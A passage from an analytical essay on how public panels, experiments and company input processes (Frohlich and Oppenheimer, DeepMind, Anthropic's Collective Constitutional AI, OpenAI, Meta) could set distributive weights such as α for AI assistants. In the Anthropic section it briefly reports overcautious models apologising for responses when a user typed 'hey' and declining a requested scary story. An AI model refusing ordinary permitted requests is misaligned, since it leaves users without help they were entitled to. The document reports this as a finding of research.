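
In the basic version, the students first had to pass a short test on the principles. They then made four individual choices, paid at a dollar for every $10,000 of income, and drew slips from a bag to learn their income class. Next, the group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average. Members could propose their own principles, and a principle won only if all five voted for it in a secret ballot. The experimenters took an income distribution that fitted the winning principle and assigned the students to its classes at random. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked any distribution at random. The students did not know in advance which distributions were available.

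Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Poland, where the organisers called a vote after five minutes and closed the session at the first deadlock. Including a few groups that decided by majority, 81 chose a principle. About 78% chose a floor constraint, ten groups chose the highest average, and one chose maximin. Under the basic conditions, all 14 North American groups chose a floor, as did 9 of the 12 Polish groups that agreed. The students' backgrounds did not predict which principle their group chose.

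The transcripts give some idea why. Students who argued for a floor talked about hunger, housing and crime. Many worried that a high floor would leave people with no reason to work, and they disliked a range constraint because it would cap what they could earn. One wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Some groups tried to separate the deserving poor from people who would rather not work.

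In most sessions, the students' pay depended on a random draw, so nothing they said about work could affect it. They seem to have drawn on their opinions about real economies, as respondents to the Finnish tax question probably did. This makes the results more informative about what people want from an economy, and less informative about how they would weigh gains and losses where nobody earns anything, as among the users of an AI assistant.

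In different versions of the experiment, Frohlich and Oppenheimer also removed every mention of justice from the instructions, widened the spread of incomes in the practice rounds, or credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it. None of these changes moved the chosen floor by a statistically significant amount, although each comparison had only three to seven groups in each condition. In a later experiment with a different design, *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) similarly found that participants in an experimental democracy generally accepted stark inequality as long as a strong income floor was in place.

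### How much the discussion changed

The students ranked the four principles several times during a session. The table shows the share who put each principle first, out of just over 400 students.

| Principle ranked first | At the start | Before discussion | After the group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with a floor | 57% | 57% | 70% |
| Highest average | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Average with a range limit | 13% | 10% | 7% |
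| Maximin | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Floors were already the favourite when the students had read only a few lines about each principle. Discussion then raised support for them by about 13 percentage points, and the need for unanimity explains much of the remaining gap between individual preferences and group decisions. Every member's first choice matched the group's decision in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups. In the other 56, at least one person voted for a principle they ranked lower, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that the usual decision was partly a compromise.

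In ten further sessions, the experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 without discussion. Of the 50 students, 25 ranked floors first before the announcement and 25 did afterwards. This suggests that the discussion and vote changed minds in the other sessions, since learning that a floor would apply did not. However, the comparison group was small, and its students, unlike those in most of the other sessions, were asked to work for their pay.

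A panel's discussion can also go wrong. In one group, a student insisted on judging society from above, like a god, and ignored suggestions to imagine being one of the people in it. His view prevailed and the group chose the highest average, though another member said he hoped not to end up at the bottom.

Groups that agreed on a floor set it at different levels. Across 61 groups, the floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a median of $12,000. The North American averages were slightly above $10,000, which the book treats as roughly the poverty line, while the Polish average was close to $20,000. Members' general attitudes to redistribution accounted for 44% of the variation between groups, and adding location raised this to 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that groups reach the principle through impartial reasoning but settle the amount by ordinary bargaining.

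This division is awkward for a developer because the number determines which policy wins, and in these experiments it was the part that depended most on participants' political attitudes.

### Why a floor is not a value of α

Each student worked through a practice problem with four income distributions. The booklet left the averages blank at first. The figures below are based on the assumption that each class holds a fifth of households, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

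| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| Range | 20 | 15 | 17 | 6 |

The next table applies the isoelastic formula to these incomes and shows which values of α lead to the same choice as each principle.

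| Principle | Distribution chosen | Values of α that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1 | below about 0.58 |
| Floor of $12,000 or less | 1 | below about 0.58 |
| Floor of $13,000 or $14,000 | 3 | about 0.58 to 6.1 |
| Floor of $15,000 | 4 | above about 6.1 |
| Maximin | 4 | above about 6.1 |
| Range of at most $15,000 | 2 | none |

Depending on its level, a floor constraint can give the utilitarian choice, the maximin choice or something in between. One student warned that too high a floor is "kind of like doing number 1", meaning maximin. By contrast, the median floor of $12,000 would select distribution 1, as would maximising the average. The groups set their floors without seeing the distributions that would determine their pay, so they might have chosen differently with this table in front of them. Still, the 78% figure shows agreement on a type of rule and gives little information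 about how much average income people would give up for the poorest.

Some α will usually reproduce what a floor selects in a single problem, but no single α does so reliably across several problems. In the earlier example, with groups of equal size, a panel that sets a floor at a wellbeing level of 3 would choose policy B, because policy A leaves the first group at 2. If every level doubles, A gives 4 and 20 while B gives 8 and 14. Both policies then clear the floor, and the panel would choose A because its average is 12 against 11. Doubling never changes a ranking on the isoelastic curve, so no α can match the panel's choices in both cases.

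On the curve, priority fades gradually as people become better off. With a floor, raising someone to the minimum takes precedence over any gain to people above it, and beyond the minimum a unit counts the same for everyone. The floor of 3 therefore selects B however large the better-off group is, whereas the α needed to select B rises as that group grows.

A range constraint departs further from the curve. Under distribution 2, the poorest class gets $1,000 less than under distribution 3, the class just above it gets $1,000 more, and the other three classes get less. Distribution 3 is better at every α from zero upwards. Yet a $15,000 limit on the range rules out distribution 3 and selects distribution 2, which has a smaller range because the richest class loses more than the poorest. Few groups showed any lasting interest in such a limit, which suggests that strong egalitarianism in Parfit's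 sense was rare among these students.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports the only experiment of this kind about an AI assistant, consisting of five online studies with 2,508 people recruited through Prolific. Participants could not choose a floor, and they made their choices individually, without group discussion. The studies therefore test what happens when people do not know their own position, but not the effect of deliberation.

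Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees in separate fields. The other three members were bots, though participants in every study except the fourth believed they were people. Some fields had many trees and others few, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose the principle that determined whom it would help. Under one principle, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the densest fields. Under the other, it would collect trees for the players who started out most disadvantaged.

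Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they also describe it as maximising the lowest outcome, which is maximin. About half of the participants, selected at random, learned their field before choosing, and the rest chose behind the veil of ignorance and learned theirs afterwards. The table shows how the veil affected the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio |
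|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic task, larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect |

An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If 40% of people who knew their field had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would imply about 63% among those behind the veil. The first study's odds ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise (confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide. A majority of people behind the veil chose to help the least advantaged.

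After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant to a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people now had a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now faced a poor field, the corresponding figures were only 29% and 33%. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle, but this was true of both groups.

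Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. One reasoned that since they might get any field, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". In the first study, references to fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political views for no more than 2.5%. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness and not just act more cautiously. The 51% probably overstates the influence of fairness. People gave their reasons after choosing, and "fair" is the obvious word for a decision to help the disadvantaged, so the figure partly reflects how they described choices they had already made.

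In the fifth study, however, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes but no verbal descriptions of the principles, and the veil had no significant effect on what they chose. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason morally about such choices. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have influenced participants' choices in the other studies. With 235 participants, the fifth study could have missed a moderate effect. A panel's organisers would do well to test more than one wording of a principle before relying on the verdict.

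The options on offer may explain most of the difference between these results and the earlier ones, in which only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose maximin. In the pay experiment, someone who wanted a decent minimum and a high average could choose that combination. In the harvest task, the same person would have to choose between helping the worst-off and helping the best-placed, and would probably help the worst-off if the worst-off's harvest looked unacceptably small. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing principles that combine a guaranteed return with maximisation.

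In a 2023 *Nautilus* interview, "Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?", Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept with a fairly small number of online participants in the UK. They considered priority for the worst-off a good starting point for AI systems, but said experiments could not settle the principles without democratically legitimate procedures.

### Voting after playing under a rule

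*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports another DeepMind experiment, in which participants played a four-player investment game under two redistribution rules, one designed by an AI system, and then voted on the rules. In each of ten rounds, players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the redistribution rule divided it among the players. In the most unequal version, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received 2 each.

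Suppose the rich player contributes 5 coins and each of the other players contributes both of their coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. Three standard rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

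Each rule had a practical weakness. Under equal shares, people could profit from others' contributions while keeping their own coins, and contributions declined over time. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose but the outcome was very unequal. The liberal egalitarian rule encouraged poorer players to contribute, but rich players withheld coins, particularly when the others had much less.

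To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to develop a rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people tested it against other rules, and their data improved the simulation. The resulting rule rewarded players mainly for the share of their own coins that they contributed, and returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

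Human players gave the AI-designed rule 66% of votes when the alternative was strict equality, 61% when it was the libertarian rule and 54.5% when it was the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, too close to distinguish from a tie. In a separate test, Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI-designed rule to the referees' decisions by 63% to 37%.

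Players knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted, so these votes are not judgments from behind a veil of ignorance. They voted, without discussion, for the rule they wanted to use in another paid round. Poor players outnumbered rich players three to one. Even so, a rule that paid mostly the poor players got 43% of votes and lost to the AI-designed rule. Rich players had stopped contributing under the rule that favored the poor, which reduced the fund for everyone.

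The penalty for low contributors expresses an idea of desert, which the welfare function cannot represent. Suppose two players start with the same number of coins, one contributes everything and the other nothing, and they finish with 12 coins and 6. For any α, the function gives this outcome the same score whichever player has the 12, because it uses only the final amounts. A panel that cares about contribution would have to write a separate rule about it.

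It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI assistants. In the game, a player who held back coins made the others poorer. Most users of an assistant contribute nothing to a common fund beyond a subscription, and it would be odd to serve someone worse for being less attentive in a conversation. Desert might matter more where an AI system allocates something that people help to produce, such as electricity in a neighbourhood with solar panels.

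### A jury on rationing electricity

Citizens' juries have considered data sharing, biometrics and whether AI systems should give up some accuracy to be easier to explain, but few have had to say who should go without when a resource is scarce. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes one that did. Researchers in Brussels asked residents how a hypothetical AI system should distribute electricity during a brownout, including what they would require of the system and what they would forbid.

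The organisers selected 20 residents as jurors, nine of whom attended the last of the three eight-hour sessions. The jurors spent about a third of the programme learning. They heard evidence from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and took home a folder of background reading. They wrote hopeful or bleak short stories about life with the system and illustrated them with an image generator. They also drew up a priority list of households and ranked the values the system should respect.

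One exercise came close to the choice between A and B. The jurors saw two randomly selected fictional households, with only a little information about each, and had to decide which should have priority. They talked about vulnerability, solidarity and equity, and found the task emotionally difficult. Pop Stefanija and Heyman write that the implicit conclusion by the end was that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

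The jury finished with seven guiding principles. Four concern procedure: the system should exclude data that could lead to discrimination, collect as little data as possible, be open to audit in plain language, and take account of users' objections. Another forbids cutting off supply without first checking the situation. The remaining two, which concern distribution, require the system to guarantee everyone's primary needs for the sake of fairness and to redistribute in favour of the disadvantaged for the sake of solidarity.

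The fairness principle sets a floor, and the solidarity principle calls for some priority to the worse off without specifying how much. Together they work well until there is too little electricity to meet everyone's primary needs, which is when a rationing system would matter most. Suppose three households each need 3 units for their primary needs and only 6 units are available. The system could supply two households fully and leave the third with nothing, or give each household 2 units and leave all three short. The first division leaves only one household below the floor, while the second gives the worst-off household 2 units instead of none. Both divisions violate the principles, and the jury's ranking of households would help only if it also specified how far one household's needs should yield to another's.

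Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticize their own framing. They had told the facilitators to discourage discussion of whether the task needed AI, because the project was about AI. One juror objected in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The researchers also say that the emphasis on consensus left too little room for dissent. Jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could tell them because no design existed. As a result, the jury produced a list much like the abstract principles experts usually write, although it was meant to offer an alternative to them.

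The restriction also affects what the distributive principles mean. A juror who thought that engineers or social workers should handle brownouts could not say so in the verdict, and might have supported a guarantee of primary needs as the closest available safeguard. The guarantee would then reflect distrust of the system as much as a view about distribution. An AI company that asked a panel for α would face the same difficulty if the panel could not address whether the assistant should weigh users against each other at all.

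### What a panel would have to specify

Across these studies, people cared about a minimum, need, and what recipients had done or would do. A single curve can give priority to need, but it can only approximate a minimum and does not account for conduct.

Some people also refused to make trade-offs, but for different reasons. Respondents to the health surveys who always favoured the poorer group gave it absolute priority. Some Brussels jurors doubted that an AI system should be the one to resolve such conflicts. If a developer recorded both responses as extreme aversion to inequality, it would build a system that strongly favoured equality, even though these jurors wanted the system to leave the decision to someone else.

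A rule with two numbers, a minimum level and α, would fit the experimental results better. The panel would set both. The developer would discard any policy that left someone below the minimum and rank the rest by the welfare function with the panel's α. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's floor constraint is the special case with α = 0. With a floor of 3, policy B wins at any α. If all the levels double, both policies meet the floor, and A wins when α is below 0.38 and B wins when it is above.

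Applied strictly, this rule would be useless for a large assistant. Any change will leave at least one of its millions of users badly served, so the floor would exclude every policy. The panel would need a fallback, and the obvious ones conflict. Suppose one policy leaves ten people 1 unit below the floor and another leaves two people 8 units below it. The second policy leaves fewer people below the floor, but the first has a smaller total shortfall (10 units against 16) and leaves nobody as far down. The panel's choice between them would show how much weight its members put on the depth of hardship.

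Organisers have more to explain when there are two numbers and a fallback, and members can misunderstand more of it. Members would also need a description of life at the floor, since "level 3" conveys less than the students' $10,000 a year. No group in these studies discussed a floor for an AI assistant. The closest test would repeat Frohlich and Oppenheimer's procedure with the harvest task, offering a floor alongside the two existing principles and requiring each group to state its level. If most groups again chose a floor, the majority for helping the worst-off in the existing studies would seem to result largely from offering only two options.

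## Public input on written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave. Anthropic's participants voted on short written rules, and OpenAI's ranked sample responses. Neither company asked anyone to choose between policies like A and B. A few of the rules in Anthropic's exercise concerned whose interests should come first, but the final constitution included none of them.

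### From 1,127 submissions to 275 statements

Anthropic trains its models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written constitution. These judgments guide the training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to shape AI, tested whether ordinary people could supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the procedure.

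The organisers invited 1,002 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online consultation, to vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements, a threshold that reduced duplicates and nonsense.

To get the voting started, the researchers wrote 21 seed statements. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed rules unrelated to a chatbot's behaviour. Seven of the seeds drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, and the rest covered a wider range of views, including several the researchers tagged as potentially controversial.

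Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. CIP removed duplicates and anything hateful, unintelligible, irrelevant or technically infeasible, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which has the same title as the paper, gives examples of the judgment calls. One rejected statement began "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Removing it made sense for this method, because a training principle can change only how a model responds, not who may use it. It also meant that participants could not address access, which is among the most basic distributive questions about an assistant.

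Participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 per person, although their totals give 38. Either way, the average participant cast only about one vote for every eight statements that were kept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a common problem with such platforms, because most people's views on most statements remain unknown.

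### Selecting rules by consensus

Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide them into opinion groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports two groups, of 708 and 386 people, in the raw data, which still included some invalid participants.

The researchers then gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus (GAC):

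GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

Here s is the statement, g is an opinion group, P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group votes "Agree", and Π multiplies these probabilities across the groups. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with probabilities of 0.9 in one group and 0.85 in the other scores 0.765 and passes, but one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.45 and fails.

The second statement fails despite broad support. If the larger group is the one at 0.9, about 76% of all participants agree with it. When both groups agree equally, a statement needs just over 85% in each, and a statement with less than 72.3% in one group fails even if everyone in the other agrees. The formula demands far more than a majority, and Huang and colleagues chose it partly to guard against majority tyranny. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, still calls the process a kind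 of majority rule, and the principles do bind people who voted against them.

The formula is also a distributive rule. It ranks by multiplying the groups' approval, much as the welfare function at α = 1 ranks by multiplying wellbeing when groups are the same size. It gives the two opinion groups equal influence, even though one had nearly twice as many members as the other. The researchers chose this rule, so it isn't evidence of which α participants would have picked.

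Anthropic's own constitution contained 58 principles with 95 distinct ideas. The researchers had not changed the training method and wanted a constitution of familiar length, so they added public statements from the highest score down until they also had 95 ideas. They did not base the cut-off on a view about how much agreement is enough. It fell above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed.

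Chance probably decided some of the close cases. Statements received an average of at most 139 votes, of which about 49 came from the smaller group if the two groups voted at similar rates. A statement scoring 0.765 would then have a standard error of about 0.05, which is more than its distance from the cut-off.

Staff merged similar statements, so ten about objectivity and bias became four. This kept an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right choice. Finally, staff reworded the statements as instructions to the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished Public constitution had 75 principles.

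### The distributive statements

Four of the 21 seeds concerned whose interests should take priority or what the assistant owes to disadvantaged groups.

| Seed statement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities | Not among the 75 principles |
| It should address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | Not among the 75 principles |
| It should put the collective or common good above individual preferences or rights | Dropped for lack of consensus between the groups |
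| It should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare | Dropped for lack of consensus between the groups |

The paper and the blog post both present the last two as examples of conflicting public statements, but those two statements match the researchers' seed statements word for word. None of the participants' own statements in the paper's appendices gives one group priority over another. People asked for chatbot rules may not think of the assistant as something that distributes benefits.

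The paper does not print the votes on individual statements, but they are in the data the team released. Because the two dropped statements missed the cut-off, each must have had less than about 85% agreement in at least one group. Support could still have ranged from slight to a large majority, so missing the cut-off does not show that participants opposed either statement.

The first two seeds probably fell below the cut-off as well, although the appendices do not list them among the examples of excluded statements. Under the entry for diversity, the appendix on merging mistakenly repeats two statements about asking users for clarification, so readers cannot see which statements went into the principle on accepting all types of people, including those of different "economic backgrounds". If the seed on marginalized communities was one of them, the merging removed the idea of priority.

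Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both constitutions in full and shows which principles survived. One favours responses that encourage "the common good between humans", without placing it above anything else. Another asks for responses that are accessible to people with disabilities. A third calls for "treating everyone equally well", which would favour policy B if it means equal results, or policy A if it means that everyone's gains count equally.

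The constitution that Anthropic's employees had drafted came closer to setting a floor than the public one did. It included a principle, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, of respect for the right to "an adequate standard of living". But that principle concerns what a response conveys about such rights, not how well the assistant must serve its worst-off users.

### Why the filter removes distributive disagreement

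Participants can agree that an assistant should be honest or kind without giving anything up, but agreeing to put one interest above another requires a sacrifice. A consistent person can accept at most one of the seed statements on the common good and individual liberty, so in any group the shares agreeing with each cannot add up to more than 100%. At most one of the statements can pass, and only if large majorities in both groups agree with it.

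Distributive questions rarely produce majorities of that size. In the Finnish survey by Pirttilä and Uusitalo, the largest majority for the more equal wages was 72%. If two opinion groups each agreed at that rate, the score would be about 0.52, well below the cut-off. In a citizens' jury vote on the same question, a 72% majority would be a clear result.

Difficult statements are also at a disadvantage because a "Pass / Unsure" vote does not count as agreement. If a third of each group passes, the score cannot exceed 0.44, even if everyone else agrees. About a third of Layard and Oparina's respondents could make little sense of the questions about α, so this kind of filter would probably remove such questions even if everyone who understood them gave the same answer.

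Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, so it is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are even. The median across statements was 0.25. They take this as a sign of common ground that could guide AI development across political divides. People do agree on rules like honesty, but most of the statements name good qualities, so the low median is weak evidence of how people would vote when those qualities conflict.

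Anthropic describes the exercise as online deliberation, but participants only voted on statements and submitted text, without the discussion among participants that defines a mini-public. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might produce a more reflective public voice, and that seeing examples of model behaviour could have helped participants connect abstract rules with results. Discussion might also have revealed whether people who rejected priority for marginalized communities objected to the priority itself or to the word "marginalized".

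### The model trained on public rules

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The Public model used the 75 principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's 58.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
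| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people's choices between two models' responses. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the Standard model in about 53% of harmlessness comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested this with BBQ, which asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The Public model scored as less biased on all nine dimensions, including socioeconomic status. The improvement was especially large for disability, which may be due to the accessibility principle. Less stereotyping may benefit disadvantaged people, but BBQ does not measure how well a model serves them, or how much serving them better would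 disadvantage other users.

On a test of political opinions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality.

Huang and colleagues included each principle independently, without specifying which should take priority in a conflict, and acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model. For example, when they asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model declined. The public constitution contains one principle favouring the response that is "least scary" and another favouring the one that is as helpful to the user as possible. Participants had approved both ideas, but no one had asked them which should take priority when a user wants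 a frightening story.

Anthropic's staff had to set one trade-off without public input, the weight given to harmlessness data in training. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they apologised for earlier "harmful" responses when a user typed "hey". The team reduced the weight until the balance seemed right, and reported that this weighting mattered far more than they had expected. Much like α, the weight determines how much of one good the model gives up for another.

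Even a clear distributive principle might not have changed the model's behaviour as intended. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, points out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also say they had no direct measure of adherence.

### Ranking responses at OpenAI

*Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries judged responses without reading the Model Spec, the company's written rules. The researchers chose prompts for which the ideal response is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they generated three responses reflecting different realistic views and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their ranking, scored a set of criteria and wrote criteria of their own.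 Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts.

To compare these judgments with the written rules, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time, but OpenAI does not specify what counts as agreement. If the figure is the share of the six response pairs that both rankings put in the same order, two unrelated rankings would agree on about half, so 80% would be well above chance but far from complete agreement.

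Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The fairness result does not extend to distribution between users, because participants compared responses to the same prompt and never had to decide whether to serve one user worse in order to serve another better.

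The ranker may also have made the Spec look more popular than it is. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model behind the ranker had already been trained on human preference data. Where the Spec was vague, the ranker could have relied on what people usually prefer, and participants' agreement with its rankings would then have reflected that training more than the Spec's rules.

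OpenAI tested two ways to turn the rankings into changes to the Spec, both focused on the largest disagreements. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranker then applied the revised Spec, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. One version examined conversations in large batches and another examined them one at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially.

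In the other route, a researcher read the participants' judgments and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. This was slower, but the researcher caught things that the automated route missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Proposals from both routes went through internal review at OpenAI before any reached the Spec.

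If the automated route averages agreement over all rankings, a change that pleases most participants can succeed even if it moves the Spec further from what the minority wants. Anthropic's formula, GAC, penalises such changes more heavily. OpenAI reduced the risk by concentrating on preferences that participants shared and leaving their disagreements for future research. As at Anthropic, this choice sets aside the cases where views on distribution are most likely to matter.

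OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation and did not weigh trade-offs between principles. It gives the example of erotica, which participants assessed without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI also did not show participants its final proposals, so it cannot be sure that the new wording reflects what they meant.

### What votes and rankings could reveal about α

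Later work has surveyed more people and recorded their reasons. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record survey in June, with responses from nearly 52,000 Americans. Of these, 48% named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 36% named helping people with disabilities. 64% worried about AI displacing jobs. These answers show what people want from AI, but not how much they would give up to improve the lives of the worst-off.

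*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a method, not tied to either company, for building a constitution from people's stated values and their reasons for preferring one response to another. Participants preferred this constitution to one from an earlier method that inferred principles from preferences. Reasons could help a developer distinguish concern about hardship from concern about inequality, but they would not give a value for α.

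Voting on statements could supply a value of α if the statements contained numbers. Participants might vote on whether a small gain for a user at level 2 should count at least twice as much as the same gain at level 10, then at least five times as much, and so on. On the isoelastic curve, these statements imply an α of at least 0.43 and at least 1. If there were two groups with similar views, a statement would need about 85% agreement to pass Anthropic's cut-off. The highest number to pass would therefore give an α near the 15th percentile of the values participants favor, well below the median. Statements of the form "at most" would give a matching upper limit near the 85th percentile.

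A developer could learn from such a range which values nearly everyone would find too low or too high. But the range could easily be too wide to help the developer choose between A and B, whose ranking switches at 0.38. The staff who merged similar statements would also need a different rule, since "at least twice" and "at least five times" look like two versions of the same idea.

OpenAI's ranking task could narrow the range if participants ranked policies instead of responses. For example, they could rank policy A, which puts two equal groups at 2 and 10, policy B, which puts them at 4 and 7, and a new policy C, which puts everyone at 5.

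| Ranking, best first | Implied α |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | below 0.38 |
| B, A, C | 0.38 to about 0.65 |
| B, C, A | about 0.65 to 2.5 |
| C, B, A | above about 2.5 |

The two other possible rankings put B last, and no α produces them. The written explanations that OpenAI already collects would help interpret such answers. They would also be needed to identify people who want a floor, because someone who insists on a minimum level of 3 and otherwise maximises the average would rank the policies B, C, A, just like someone with an α of 1.

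The Model Spec Ranker would be of little use for this task unless the Spec stated how much weight to give the worse-off (α). If the Spec only called for fairness, the ranker would have to supply a value of α from its training, and its agreement with participants would not show that the written rule had determined the rankings. OpenAI could instead give the ranker a Spec with an explicit α and ask participants whether they accept its rankings of policies they have not yet seen.

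## Deliberative polls held with AI companies

Meta and several other companies have worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on deliberative polls, which compare people's answers before and after discussion. Anthropic's voters and OpenAI's rankers, by contrast, worked alone. Discussion changed opinions on some proposals, usually by less than a point on a scale from 0 to 10. No reported poll question covered the trade-off between total benefit and benefit to the worse-off, but organisers could add one.

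### From the first questionnaire to the second

James Fishkin, the lab's director, developed the method in the 1980s. It has since been used in over 150 polls in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

Meta's forum on generative AI, held over a weekend in October 2023, followed the usual order of a deliberative poll. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who rated proposals about chatbots from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). YouGov then assigned those interested in the event to either an invited group or a control group.

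Invited participants received briefing material, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They then met by video in small groups. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members, stepping in if people were uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Each group also drafted questions, which experts with competing views answered in plenary sessions. Afterwards, participants filled in the questionnaire again. Across the four national polls, 1,545 people took part.

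### What the control group rules out

The 1,108 people in the control group answered both questionnaires but received no briefing material and attended no sessions. News about AI between the two questionnaires should affect them as much as the participants, and so should the experience of answering the same questions twice. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change therefore removes both influences:

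effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In the United States, for example, participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell by 0.97 points. Support in the control group, which did not take part in the discussions, fell by 0.37 points, so the estimated effect of the forum is a drop of only 0.60 points. The table shows the largest effect in each country.

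| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without informing the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
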